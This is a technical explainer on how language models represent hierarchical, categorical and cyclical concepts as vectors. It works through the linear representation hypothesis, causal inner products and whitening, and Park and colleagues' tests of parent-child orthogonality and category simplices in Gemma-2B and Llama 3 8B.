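# Predicting the geometry of hierarchical, categorical and cyclical concepts in language models

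## How a language model can hold a concept as a vector

A large language model is a neural network that, given a stretch of text, assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The network represents the text as vectors, which are lists of numbers. Each vector is also a point in a space with one dimension per number, so we can measure where related concepts lie relative to one another, such as "mammal" and "animal" or the seven days of the week. Several theories predict these positions. They predict that the vector from a broader concept to a narrower one is at a right angle to the broader concept's own vector, that the members of a category sit at the corners of a triangle, a tetrahedron or a higher-dimensional equivalent, and that weekdays and months lie on a circle. Researchers have tested these predictions mainly in small models with public weights, from the Gemma,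 Llama and Mistral families. It is an open question whether they hold for the largest models of 2026.

### From text to probabilities

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token starts as a vector from a lookup table. A stack of layers then updates that vector with information from the tokens before it. A token's vector at a given layer is called its activation. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) uses Gemma 2 2B, a two-billion-parameter model from Google with 26 layers, a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, and activations of 2,304 numbers each.

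After the last layer the model has to turn an activation into a prediction. For this it holds a second vector for every token in the vocabulary, the unembedding vector, which stays the same whatever the text. The score of a token is the inner product of the final activation with that token's unembedding vector: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In the notation of Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, λ(x) is the final activation for the text x, γ(y) is the unembedding vector of token y, and

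P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′)),

where the sum runs over all tokens y′ in the vocabulary.

Suppose a model has two-dimensional vectors and a vocabulary of four words, and the text so far produces the activation (1, 0.5). The middle columns of the table give the resulting scores and probabilities. The last column gives the probabilities after someone adds (0, 1) to the activation, making it (1, 1.5).

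| Token | Unembedding vector | Score | Probability | Probability after adding (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | (−1, −1) | −1.5 | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| woman | (−1, 1) | −0.5 | 8.7% | 11.4% |
| king | (1, −1) | 0.5 | 23.7% | 4.2% |
| queen | (1, 1) | 1.5 | 64.4% | 83.9% |

The addition raises the total for the two female words from 73% to 95%. The total for the two royal words stays at 88%.

### Concepts as directions

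The toy model behaves this way because the step from "king" to "queen" and the step from "man" to "woman" are the same vector, (0, 2). Mikolov and colleagues reported in 2013 that the same relation holds approximately in the word vectors of an early neural language model, where king − queen ≈ man − woman. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the later interest to this finding. The linear representation hypothesis generalises such cases to the claim that a model encodes a concept as a direction in its vector space.

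*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2024) defines precisely what it means for a vector to represent a concept, for concepts that come with pairs of words differing only in that concept. A vector represents "male or female" if adding any positive multiple of it to the activation raises the probability of a female word in every context, and does not change the probabilities of any concept that can vary independently of gender, such as whether the text is in French or English. The vector (0, 1) meets this definition in the toy model. The paper reports finding such directions in Llama 2 7B for gender, translation, plurals and the relation of country to capital, but not for the relation of part to whole.

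The evidence for the hypothesis has been uneven from the beginning. According to Lee and colleagues, word vectors from an algorithm called GloVe solved 75% of one set of "a is to b as c is to what" puzzles and fewer than 30% of a larger set. Lee and colleagues also distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis, that every concept in a network is a direction, from a weak form, that some are. The weak form is nearly impossible to refute, because its defenders can treat any failed case as an exception. Researchers can test a narrower claim about one concept, in one model, at one place in the network, on one set of data.

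A single direction is not enough to represent the concepts in the theories above, for a different reason in each case. "King" and "queen" differ only in gender, but no word differs from "dog" only in not being an animal. A direction also has no length, since any positive multiple of it represents the concept equally well, and without lengths one cannot add "animal" to whatever distinguishes a mammal from other animals. Park and colleagues therefore define concept vectors, which are directions with a length that the theory fixes.

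A category with several members is also hard to represent along a single direction, because placing mammal, bird, reptile and fish on one line puts them in an order, with two of them at the ends. The probabilities of four alternatives have three independent ratios, and moving along one direction changes the logarithms of these ratios only in a fixed proportion to one another. A model needs at least three directions to change each ratio without changing the other two.

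The days of the week repeat in a cycle, so Sunday is as close to Monday as Monday is to Tuesday. No arrangement on a straight line can keep every pair of consecutive days equally close. Engels and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models represent the days on a circle, and Lee and colleagues count this among the evidence against the strong form of the hypothesis.

### Angles and principal components

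Testing a claim about shape requires a way to measure angles. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, −1 when they point in opposite directions and 0 when they are at right angles. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually nearly at right angles. In Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.02 in magnitude, which is 1/√2,304.

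The angle also depends on the choice of coordinates, which can change without affecting the model's behaviour. In the toy model, replace every unembedding vector (a, b) by (a + b, b) and every activation (c, d) by (c, d − c). All inner products between activations and unembedding vectors stay the same, so all probabilities do too. But the angle between the step from "woman" to "queen" and the step from "king" to "queen" changes from 90 degrees to 45. A right angle in a language model is therefore meaningful only once the coordinates are fixed. Park, Choe and Veitch choose coordinates that make freely varying concepts perpendicular, and estimate that choice by whitening, a rescaling that evens out the spread of the unembedding vectors. Other choices are possible, so *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ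 in which representations count as the same.

Researchers cannot plot 2,304 dimensions directly, so they usually plot principal components. For the twelve months, they treat each month's activation as a point and shift the twelve points so that their average lies at the origin. The first principal component is the direction along which the points vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. A plot of the first two components shows the points projected onto the plane that preserves the most variation. This plot can still omit much of the variation, since twelve points can vary along up to eleven perpendicular directions.

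### What word counts imply about word vectors

Some of the predictions start from the softmax formula. Others start from counts of words in text and rely on a result about a much simpler kind of model. The word2vec algorithm, which Mikolov and colleagues also published in 2013, has no layers and gives each word one vector that is the same in every context. Training raises the inner product between the vectors of words that occur near each other and lowers it for words drawn at random.

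Let P<sub>i</sub> be the frequency of word i, and P<sub>ij</sub> the probability of finding words i and j together in a short window of text. If words fell independently of one another, P<sub>ij</sub> would equal P<sub>i</sub>P<sub>j</sub>. The normalised co-occurrence matrix M* is a table of departures from that baseline:

M*<sub>ij</sub> = (P<sub>ij</sub> − P<sub>i</sub>P<sub>j</sub>) / ½(P<sub>ij</sub> + P<sub>i</sub>P<sub>j</sub>).

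The entry is 0 for a pair that occurs together exactly as often as chance predicts, 1 for a pair that occurs together at three times the chance rate, and −2 for a pair that never occurs together. No entry can exceed 2. Moderate entries are close to the logarithm of P<sub>ij</sub>/P<sub>i</sub>P<sub>j</sub>, an older measure called pointwise mutual information. At three times the chance rate, the logarithm is 1.10, compared with 1 for the entry.

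Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, showed how this matrix enters. They replaced word2vec's loss, the quantity that training drives down, by a polynomial that approximates it for short vectors. Write s for the inner product of the vectors of words i and j. Apart from weights that the user of the algorithm can set, the pair contributes

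P<sub>ij</sub>(s²/4 − s) + P<sub>i</sub>P<sub>j</sub>(s²/4 + s)

to the loss. Set the derivative with respect to s to zero, solve, and the answer is s = M*<sub>ij</sub>. So training pulls the table of all inner products towards M*.

The word vectors have too few coordinates to reproduce the whole table, M*. In the main experiments of Karkada and colleagues, the table covers 10,000 words, but each word has only 200 coordinates. An eigenvector of M* is a list of numbers, one per word, that multiplication by M* only rescales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. M* is a sum of terms, one for each eigenvector, weighted by the eigenvalues, and vectors with d coordinates can reproduce at most d of these terms. The theorem is that training keeps the d terms with the largest eigenvalues, provided that these eigenvalues are positive and the weights make all word pairs count equally. Word i's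 k-th coordinate is then its entry in the k-th eigenvector times the square root of the k-th eigenvalue, up to a rotation of all the word vectors together.

For example, suppose there are two words, and M* has diagonal entries of 1 and off-diagonal entries of 0.5. One eigenvector gives both words the same value and has eigenvalue 1.5, and the other gives them opposite values and has eigenvalue 0.5. The recipe puts the words at (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), whose inner product is 0.5, matching their entry in M*. If only the first coordinate is kept, both words are at 0.87 and can't be told apart.

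The leading eigenvectors of M* are therefore the principal directions of the word vectors, and the eigenvalues give the variance along them. If we can derive the eigenvectors from a regularity in the counts, we can predict the shape the word vectors form without training a model.

On two billion tokens of Wikipedia, vectors computed directly from M* did almost as well as word2vec on a standard analogy test, solving 66.3% compared with 68.0%. The same procedure applied to pointwise mutual information solved only 8.4%, even though the two matrices are nearly equal for word pairs that co-occur about as often as chance predicts. Pointwise mutual information is a logarithm that approaches minus infinity for pairs that rarely co-occur, so the vectors are largely fitted to those pairs. The theorem assumes one set of vectors, whereas word2vec normally has two, and it doesn't cover transformers such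 as Gemma, Llama and Mistral. Measurements are needed to determine whether the same eigenvectors appear in those models.

### Three questions for every shape

For each shape, we can ask whether it is present, what produces it, and whether the model computes with it. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

Whether researchers find a concept in a model depends partly on how they define it. Lee and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Nanda and colleagues used linear probes, simple classifiers that take an activation as input, to recover the board state from a small model that predicts Othello moves. Probes for "black stone or white stone" were only 62 to 75% accurate, while probes for "my stone or your stone" reached 99%. The choice of layer also matters. The softmax derivations concern only the activation after the last layer, but experiments tend to find the clearest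 directions in the middle layers, and nobody has fully explained the mismatch.

The theories disagree about what produces a shape. Park and colleagues derive the geometry of hierarchies from the requirement that a concept vector change one thing in the output and nothing else. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, argue that the statistics of text are enough to produce this geometry, so something similar should appear in word2vec. Both theories predict a good fit in Gemma, so finding one cannot by itself show which is right. Finding the same shape in a model too simple for Park and colleagues' explanation to apply could help distinguish them, as could finding a detail that only one theory predicts.

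A probe may recover information from an activation that the rest of the model's computation doesn't use, so a successful probe or a clear plot doesn't show that the model uses the information. Researchers usually test this by steering, which means changing an activation and observing the effect on the output. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues strengthened a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model began to write about the bridge. A circle of weekdays needs a stricter test, because making the model talk about weekdays wouldn't show that it uses the circle. Researchers have to move the activation from one day's position on the circle to another's and check that the answer changes to the matching day.

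## Parent and child concepts at right angles in Gemma and Llama

In June 2024, Park and colleagues published the claim that the difference between a model's "mammal" and "animal" vectors is at a right angle to the "animal" vector. They revised the paper for ICLR 2025, adding a second model and several controls. They derive the right angle from how the model's predictions should change when someone adds the "animal" vector to the activation. This derivation requires coordinates in which angles are meaningful, which they took from their earlier paper.

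### Coordinates that make free concepts perpendicular

We can look for a concept such as gender in the difference between the unembedding vectors of "queen" and "king", or in the steering vector that makes female words more likely when we add it to an activation. As in the toy model, a change of coordinates can alter the angles between word differences without altering any probability. Training depends on the vectors only through the probabilities, so it doesn't determine whether "queen" minus "king" is at a right angle to "roi" minus "king" ("roi" is French for "king").

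In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch take the missing condition from language. They call two concepts causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense. Gender and English-or-French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist, but English-or-French and English-or-Russian are not, because a word can't be French and Russian at once. An inner product is causal if it puts the word differences of any two separable concepts at right angles.

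In such coordinates, the word difference and the steering vector for gender point in the same direction. The steering vector must have a positive inner product with "queen" minus "king", and a zero inner product with "roi" minus "king" and with the word difference of every other separable concept. The vector "queen" minus "king" itself meets these conditions, and it gives the only direction that does if there are enough separable concepts to span the space.

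Finding the inner product from the concepts themselves would require measuring as many of them as the space has dimensions. Park, Choe and Veitch avoid this with an assumption about words. If we draw a word at random from the vocabulary and learn that it is French, we learn next to nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The assumption concerns the vocabulary and not running text, where French passages might well mention men more often. In terms of vectors, the projections of a random unembedding vector on the steering vectors of two separable concepts are uncorrelated. It follows that separable concepts are perpendicular under the inner product

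⟨u, v⟩ = u · Cov(γ)<sup>−1</sup> v,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. We get the same angles from the ordinary inner product if we first whiten the vectors:

g(y) = Cov(γ)<sup>−1/2</sup> (γ(y) − E[γ]),

where E[γ] is the average unembedding vector. If the vectors had a standard deviation of 10 along one coordinate and 1 along another, with no correlation, whitening would divide the first coordinate by 10 and leave the second alone.

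Whitening gives one of many inner products that make separable concepts perpendicular. In d dimensions, an inner product has d(d + 1)/2 free numbers, and the right angles between d separable concepts fix only d(d − 1)/2 of them. The remaining d numbers stretch or shrink the space along each concept's axis. Park, Choe and Veitch set them all to 1 for simplicity and write that they have no principle for choosing them. Stretching an axis keeps the axes perpendicular but changes the angle between directions that mix several axes. "Animal" and "mammal" are not separable, so they can't both be axes, and the angle between them may depend on this unjustified choice.

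The evidence for whitening in the earlier paper comes from 27 concepts in Llama 2 7B, most of them grammatical. Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular under the whitened inner product. The exceptions formed clusters, mainly among ten concepts about verb forms and among four pairs of languages. Capitalisation also overlapped with the pairs of languages that involve English or German, perhaps because German capitalises every noun. Park, Choe and Veitch also used the inner product to convert the average difference between male and female words into a steering vector. When they added this vector to the activation for "Long live the", the most likely next word changed from "king" to "queen".

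### What the "animal" vector must leave alone

This method needs pairs of words that differ in only one concept. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that this excludes many concepts, such as truthfulness, which doesn't correspond to any pairs of tokens. Park and colleagues relax the requirement by describing a concept through the list of all tokens that have it. The list for "mammal" includes "dog", "cats" and "Tiger". This allows concepts like "animal" and "mammal", but not truthfulness, which has no list of words either.

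"Mammal" is a child concept of "animal" if every token on the mammal list is also on the animal list. Park and colleagues call this relation "subordinate" and extend it to choices between alternatives. The choice between dog and cat is subordinate to "mammal", because both are mammals. The choice between dog and eagle is not subordinate to the choice between mammal and bird, because a dog is a mammal and an eagle is a bird.

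The earlier definition of a steering vector requires it to leave unchanged only the concepts that can vary independently of the target concept. A vector for "animal" could not affect the choice between English and French, but it could favour mammals over birds, since a word can't be a mammal without being an animal. Such a vector would be a mixture of "animal" and "mammal". Park and colleagues therefore also require the vector to leave every subordinate choice unchanged. Adding the "animal" vector to the activation must raise the probability of an animal word without changing the odds of a mammal against a bird, or of a dog against a tiger.

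### Why every animal word has the same projection

This requirement is much stronger than it looks. In their conference talk, Park and colleagues used the prompt "I have a", with "flower", "car", "tiger" and "dog" as possible next words. Adding a vector to the activation changes each word's score by the inner product of that vector with the word's unembedding vector, so the log odds of "dog" against "tiger" change by the difference between their inner products. The choice between "dog" and "tiger" is subordinate to "animal", so adding the animal vector must leave these log odds unchanged, which means both words must have the same inner product with it. The same is true of any two animal words, and of any two non-animal words, such as "flower" and "car", since the choice between them lies entirely within "not an animal".

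So the animal vector's inner product with each unembedding vector can take only two values, one for animals and one for everything else. The value for animals must be larger, because adding the animal vector makes animals more likely. Subtracting the same vector from every unembedding vector doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so we can shift the lower value to zero. Park and colleagues show that a single shift does this for many concepts at once if their vectors are linearly independent.

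This also fixes the length that a direction lacks. Take the animal direction with length 1, and suppose that every animal word has projection 2 on it. Park and colleagues then give the vector length 2. The inner product of the vector with each animal word becomes 4, which is also the vector's squared length. In general, for a concept vector *v*,

*v* · g(y) / |*v*|² = 1 if token y has the concept, and 0 if it does not.

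The table shows an idealised three-dimensional model that satisfies the formula. The animal vector is *a* = (2, 0, 0) and the mammal vector is *m* = (2, 2, 0). The last three columns show how much adding the vector to the activation changes each token's score.

| Token | Unembedding vector | Adding *a* | Adding *m* | Adding *m* − *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (2, 2, 1) | +4 | +8 | +4 |
| tiger | (2, 2, −1) | +4 | +8 | +4 |
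| eagle | (2, −2, 0) | +4 | 0 | −4 |
| flower | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No real model will match this exactly. Gemma-2B has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and vectors with 2,048 entries, so an exact animal vector would have to satisfy about 256,000 equations with 2,048 unknowns. Park and colleagues expect the projections to scatter around the two values, with a spread small compared with the gap between them.

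### The right angles and their proofs

The main prediction is that the parent's vector is perpendicular to the difference between child and parent (*a* ⊥ *m* − *a*). As the last column of the table shows, adding *m* − *a* makes mammals more likely and other animals less likely without changing the scores of non-animals, so it is a steering vector for the choice between mammals and other animals. That choice is subordinate to "animal", so adding *a* must not affect it. In coordinates where the steering vector for a choice points the same way as the word differences for that choice, *a* can leave the choice unaffected only if it is perpendicular to *m* − *a*.

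Park and colleagues justify the last step by "the property of the causal inner product". But the earlier paper proved that property for separable concepts, and the choice between mammals and other animals is not separable from "animal". The equal projections don't imply the right angle by themselves. For example, halving the second coordinate of every token in the table leaves the animal vector at (2, 0, 0), and the formula for concept vectors then gives *m* = (0.8, 1.6, 0). All animal words still have equal projections on *a*, and all mammal words on *m*, but the angle between *a* and *m* − *a* is 127 degrees. So the right angle depends on how far the space is stretched along each axis, which separability doesn't determine. The theorem needs the property to hold for nested concepts too, and measurements have to show whether it does in the whitened coordinates of a real model.

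The other right angles follow more easily. Let *b* be the vector for "bird". Both *m* − *a* and *b* − *a* are perpendicular to the animal vector *a*, so their difference *b* − *m*, the step from mammal to bird, is too.

Let *p* be the vector for "plant". Mammals and birds both lie outside "plant", so adding *p* must not change the odds between them. This means that *p*, like *a*, is perpendicular to *b* − *m*. Their difference *a* − *p* is therefore also perpendicular to *b* − *m*, so the step from plant to animal is at a right angle to the step from mammal to bird.

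The remaining prediction concerns three levels, for example animal, mammal and carnivore. Let *k* be the carnivore vector. Because each difference is perpendicular to its parent, Pythagoras gives |*m* − *a*|² = |*m*|² − |*a*|², and likewise for carnivore and mammal and for carnivore and animal. Adding the first two equations gives

|*m* − *a*|² + |*k* − *m*|² = |*k*|² − |*a*|² = |*k* − *a*|².

By Pythagoras again, the step from animal to mammal is perpendicular to the step from mammal to carnivore.

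A child's vector is the parent's vector plus something perpendicular to it, so "animal" and "mammal" can't themselves be at a right angle. The cosine between them is the parent's length divided by the child's, |*a*|/|*m*|. In the table this is 2/2.83, or 0.71, an angle of 45 degrees. If a child adds little to its parent, the cosine will be close to 1. This matters for researchers who break activations down into a list of separate features, because one feature for "animal" and another for "mammal" would overlap heavily. Park and colleagues suggest looking for "animal" and "mammal minus animal" instead.

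The prediction also depends on the vectors' lengths. If we shrink *a* and *m* in the table to length 1, the angle between *a* and *m* − *a* becomes 112.5 degrees. So we could not state the prediction in a theory that assigned each concept only a direction.

Park and colleagues also expect siblings such as "mammal" and "bird" to have similar vectors, since both contain *a*, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. In the idealised model the bird vector is (2, −2, 0), and its inner product with the mammal vector is zero. The animal part they share adds to the inner product, but their other parts point in opposite directions and subtract the same amount.

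### Building 957 concept vectors from WordNet

To test the theory, Park and colleagues took concepts with known parents from WordNet, a database of English words organised by the "is a kind of" relation. Its entries, called synsets, are sets of synonyms that share one meaning. For each synset, they listed every word in it or in any synset below it, so "dog" is on the lists for both "mammal" and "animal". A word with several meanings can be on the lists for all of them, although the model has only one unembedding vector for it. They added plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms, then kept the 593 noun synsets and 364 verb synsets with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary.

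When a WordNet parent had only one child, Park and colleagues merged the two, and when a child had several parents, they used one of them. WordNet's categories can be unfamiliar (the synsets below "animal" include "chordate", "young" and "domestic animal"), so for their figures showing mammals, birds and fish they used word lists from ChatGPT-4, which they checked by hand.

The main model was Gemma-2B, from the first generation of Gemma models. It is not the later Gemma 2 2B. For each synset, Park and colleagues whitened the unembedding vectors and estimated a concept vector by a variant of linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for finding the direction that best separates two groups. Let E(g<sub>w</sub>) be the average vector of the words on the list for synset w, and Cov(g<sub>w</sub>) their covariance matrix. The direction is

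u = Cov(g<sub>w</sub>)<sup>−1</sup> E(g<sub>w</sub>), rescaled to length 1.

The average points from the origin, which is the centre of the whole vocabulary, towards the words on the list. Multiplying by the inverse covariance gives less weight to directions in which those words differ. This suits the theory, which requires all the words on the list to have the same projection. When Park and colleagues used the average alone, the projections varied more.

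The covariance matrix is hard to estimate. With 50 words in a space of 2,048 dimensions, the words vary in at most 49 directions, so the ordinary estimate has zero variance in all the others and no inverse. Park and colleagues used the Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage estimator, which mixes the ordinary estimate with a matrix that has equal variance in every direction, and a generalised inverse.

The length of the concept vector *v* is the average projection of the list's words on u. As a result, the average of *v* · g(y) / |*v*|² over the words used to estimate *v* is exactly 1, even if they are as unrelated as "sandwich", "running" and "Tuesday". The theory can therefore be tested only on words that were not used in the estimate.

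### Projections of held-out words

In the final version, Park and colleagues estimated each vector from 70% of the words on its list and tested it on the other 30% (80% and 20% in the first version). The held-out words had average projections close to 1 for most noun synsets, and random words had projections close to 0. When Park and colleagues randomly reassigned the unembedding vectors among the tokens, the held-out projections also fell to about 0. The verb synsets gave similar results. The paper plots these results with one point per synset but doesn't report how many synsets failed.

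The final version also shows the standard deviation of the projections for each synset, whereas the first version showed the uncertainty of the average. The standard deviation is more informative because the theorem is about every word, and the average could be 1 even if half the animal words were at 0 and half at 2.

The test is good evidence that the word lists correspond to something in Gemma's unembedding vectors, but it is easier to pass than the theorem suggests. The lists contain several forms of the same word, and nothing in the described procedure prevents these forms from being split between the training and test sets. The estimator may have been fitted to "dog" and "Dogs" and then tested on "dogs", which probably has a similar vector.

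The random words are also an easy comparison. According to the theorem, "eagle" should have a projection of zero on the mammal vector, just like "flower". But few of the 256,000 tokens in the vocabulary are names of animals, so random words hardly test whether this is true of other animals. It may not be, because the bird and mammal vectors are similar. Park and colleagues note that their concept vectors are close to the averages of the words on the lists. If so, the average bird word has a positive projection on the mammal vector, and adding "mammal" to an activation would make birds more likely too.

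### Measured angles between parents and children

Park and colleagues then drew a heatmap of the cosine between the concept vectors for every pair of noun synsets, next to a heatmap of how close the synsets are in WordNet. The two heatmaps look alike. Parents and children have high cosines, as the theory requires, and so do siblings. A close-up of 15 synsets under "animal", from "invertebrate" to "odd-toed ungulate", has the same pattern.

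To test the main prediction, they computed the cosine between each parent's vector and the difference between child and parent. It was close to 0 across the noun hierarchy, even when they estimated each vector from a separate random 70% of its words. The cosine between the step from grandparent to parent and the step from parent to child was also close to 0. The results were the same for verbs.

The right angles depend on whitening. When Park and colleagues centred the unembedding vectors without whitening them, the cosines between parents and differences were no longer close to 0. The angles in the whitened coordinates could have differed from the prediction but matched it, which partly addresses the worry about the missing step in the proof.

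The right angles may not reflect what the words mean. In 2,048 dimensions, nearly all pairs of random vectors are close to perpendicular, and some right angles arise because the child's word list is part of the parent's. Park and colleagues ran controls for both explanations. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of the two papers, argues that the orthogonality occurs "practically everywhere, even at places they should not".

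### Effects on the odds between words

Park and colleagues also tested the requirement from which the theory started. They took the step from one parent concept to another, such as from "plant" to "animal", scaled it to length 1 and added it to the activation. They then measured how the log odds changed between a plant word and an animal word, and between a mammal word and a reptile word. The theory predicts a large change for plants and animals and none for mammals and reptiles. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the change over all pairs of words.

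| Vector added | Change for words of the two parents | Child concepts | Change for words of the two children |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal, reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal, food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete, player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

On average the prediction holds well. Adding the step from "plant" to "animal" multiplies the odds of an animal word against a plant word by about 170, and leaves the average log odds between mammals and reptiles almost unchanged. But the change in log odds varies across individual pairs with a standard deviation of 1.22, so the odds between a typical mammal and reptile shift by a factor of about 3 in one direction or the other. The definition requires the odds to stay the same for every such pair, and the vector achieves this only on average.

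These figures can be calculated from the unembedding vectors alone, without running the model. Adding a vector changes the log odds between two words by the inner product of that vector with the difference between the words' unembedding vectors, and this change is the same for every text. Park and colleagues also estimated the concept vectors from the full word lists, with no words held out, so the large changes for the parents are partly a result of how the vectors were estimated. The small changes for the children are more informative, because the estimation method doesn't explicitly require the "animal" vector to affect mammals and reptiles equally.

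### Llama 3, and the limits of the output layer

The final version repeats the noun tests on Meta's Llama 3 8B. The held-out projections, the heatmaps and the right angles, both between a parent and the child's difference from it and across three levels, were similar to those in Gemma, and Park and colleagues call the findings "largely analogous". They tested the verbs and the changes in odds only in Gemma. The paper's evidence for hierarchical orthogonality therefore comes from two models of modest size, made by different companies, and neither showed an obvious failure of the theory.

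Both tests cover only the output layer. The concept vectors come from the unembedding vectors, so the WordNet test didn't require running the model on any text. The results describe how the vectors for the model's output words are arranged relative to one another, but they don't show that Gemma's activation moves along the animal vector when the text is about a dog, or that any earlier layer has the same arrangement. The whitening also comes from the unembedding vectors, so it has no obvious equivalent in the middle of the network. Park and colleagues leave the geometry of the internal layers as an open question, which later experiments have investigated.

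*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, questions whether one set of coordinates is enough even at the output. It argues that two activations should count as close if they lead to similar predictions. For small steps, this distance depends on the covariance of the unembedding vectors, with each token weighted by its current probability. The weights change with the text, so the angles do too. Whitening weights all tokens equally, which is correct only for an activation of zero, where every token is equally likely.

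The difference affects steering. Suppose a model gives "father" a probability of 50%, "friend" 49.9% and "mother" 0.1%, and someone adds a gender vector that lowers the score of "father" by 3 and raises that of "mother" by 3. The score of "friend" doesn't change, but its probability rises to 92%, because "father" has lost most of its share and "mother" is still rare. A stronger push would make "mother" the most likely word, but at intermediate strengths the model would mostly write "friend". *The Information Geometry of Softmax* reports a similar effect in Gemma 3 4B, where steering verbs towards the third person temporarily raised the probability of the unrelated word "to". It proposes adding the vector to the average unembedding vector that the model predicts, then finding the activation that produces the new average. In the same example, this moved probability directly from "maintain"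 and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates".

This objection does not undermine the equal projections of animal words, because the change in the odds between two words is the same for every text. It is a more serious problem for the right angle between "animal" and "mammal minus animal", because that angle is between two steering vectors and its size depends on which covariance we use to measure it.

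## Categories as simplices in Gemma

Park and colleagues' second prediction concerns all the members of a category together, whereas the right angles concern one parent and one child at a time. The vectors for "mammal", "bird", "fish" and "reptile", for example, should be the corners of a tetrahedron. The first version of their paper presented this prediction as a theorem and illustrated it with a plot of Gemma-2B's vectors, but the version published at ICLR claims less in its main text.

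### Polytopes and simplices

Park and colleagues represent a category by the convex hull of its members' concept vectors, the set of all weighted averages of those vectors with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. For two members, the hull is the line segment between their vectors. The convex hull of any finite set of points is a polytope, so this definition predicts nothing. It applies equally well to "dog, sandwich, running", a list they call unnatural.

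A simplex is a shape in which no corner lies in the flat space through the others. A simplex with k corners therefore spans k − 1 dimensions and is called a (k − 1)-simplex. Three points on a line do not form a simplex, and neither do four points in a plane.

By the theorem, a category's k concept vectors form a (k − 1)-simplex if its members are mutually exclusive and if, for every way of dividing probability among them, some activation makes the model divide it that way. Park and colleagues suggest the second condition as one possible meaning of a "natural" category.

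### Why three members cannot lie on one line

If a model has one word per category and its unembedding vectors lie on a line, with "mammal" at −1, "bird" at 0 and "fish" at 1, then an activation t gives the words scores of −t, 0 and t. Raising t multiplies the odds of "fish" against "bird" and of "bird" against "mammal" by the same factor. The probability of "bird" never exceeds one third, so no activation gives "bird" 50% and the other two words 25% each.

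If "bird" moves off the line to (0, 1), with "mammal" at (−1, 0) and "fish" at (1, 0), an activation (s, t) gives mammal, bird and fish the scores −s, t and s. Changing t changes the odds of "bird" against both other words without changing the odds between those two. The activation (0, 0.69) produces the 25%, 50%, 25% split, and other activations produce every other split in which no share is zero. Softmax never gives a probability of zero, so the theorem's "every distribution" can only mean every distribution without zeros.

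Park and colleagues make the same kind of argument about the concept vectors. If the vectors for mammal, bird and fish lay on a line, no step along that line could change the probability of fish without changing the odds between mammal and bird. If they form a triangle, a step towards the fish corner, at a right angle to the opposite side, changes the probability of fish and leaves those odds the same. Park and colleagues extend the argument to categories with more members by induction.

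This proof covers only steps along the line, but an activation can also move off it. The formula for concept vectors gives a proof without this limitation. A fish word has an inner product of zero with the mammal and bird vectors, and therefore with every point on the line through them. Its inner product with the fish vector is positive, so the fish vector can't be on that line. The same reasoning applies to any number of members.

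The shorter argument doesn't use the condition about probability distributions. If exact concept vectors exist for "dog", "sandwich" and "running", they also form a triangle. The simplex therefore follows from the existence of concept vectors alone and doesn't distinguish natural categories from arbitrary ones.

The conclusion is also weak, because it requires the corners to be independent but does not require equal sides. If "bird" were at (0, 0.001) in the example, the three points would still form a triangle, though the model would need an activation of (0, 693) to reach the same split. Four random vectors in Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions almost always form a tetrahedron.

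The prediction isn't trivial for large sets of words, because it must fail for them. In the earlier toy model, "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" are the corners of a square. The scores of "man" and "queen" always have the same sum as those of "woman" and "king", so the model can't give "man" and "queen" more than 25% each while keeping them equally likely. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) relates this kind of limit to the polytope around the unembedding vectors. A softmax layer can single out any k words as equally likely only if every k corners form a face. "Man" and "queen" don't form a face because no edge connects opposite corners of a square. In a simplex, every group of corners forms a face. But a simplex in 2,048 dimensions has at most 2,049 corners, so Gemma-2B's 256,000 tokens can't form one, although four classes of animals easily can.

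### Mammals, birds, fish and reptiles in Gemma-2B

For the test, Park and colleagues sorted their list of animal words from ChatGPT-4 into six classes: mammals, birds, fish, reptiles, amphibians and insects. They used only tokens that begin with a space, since Gemma uses these for whole words. They then estimated a vector for each class with the same whitening and estimator as in the WordNet tests. Their two 3D plots show the whole vocabulary in grey and the animal words in colour.

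The first plot shows the space spanned by the mammal, bird and fish vectors, whose tips form a triangle. The projection of the animal vector is perpendicular to this triangle, as hierarchical orthogonality requires. All three classes are therefore equally far along the animal vector and differ only within the plane of the triangle. The second plot adds reptiles, and the four classes form a tetrahedron. Its axes span the differences between the mammal vector and the other three.

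In the exact theory, all the words of a class fall on one point in such a plot, and that point is the class's corner if the class vectors are at right angles to one another. Real words scatter, and Park, the paper's first author, described them in a reply to critics as "slightly dispersed" around the corners.

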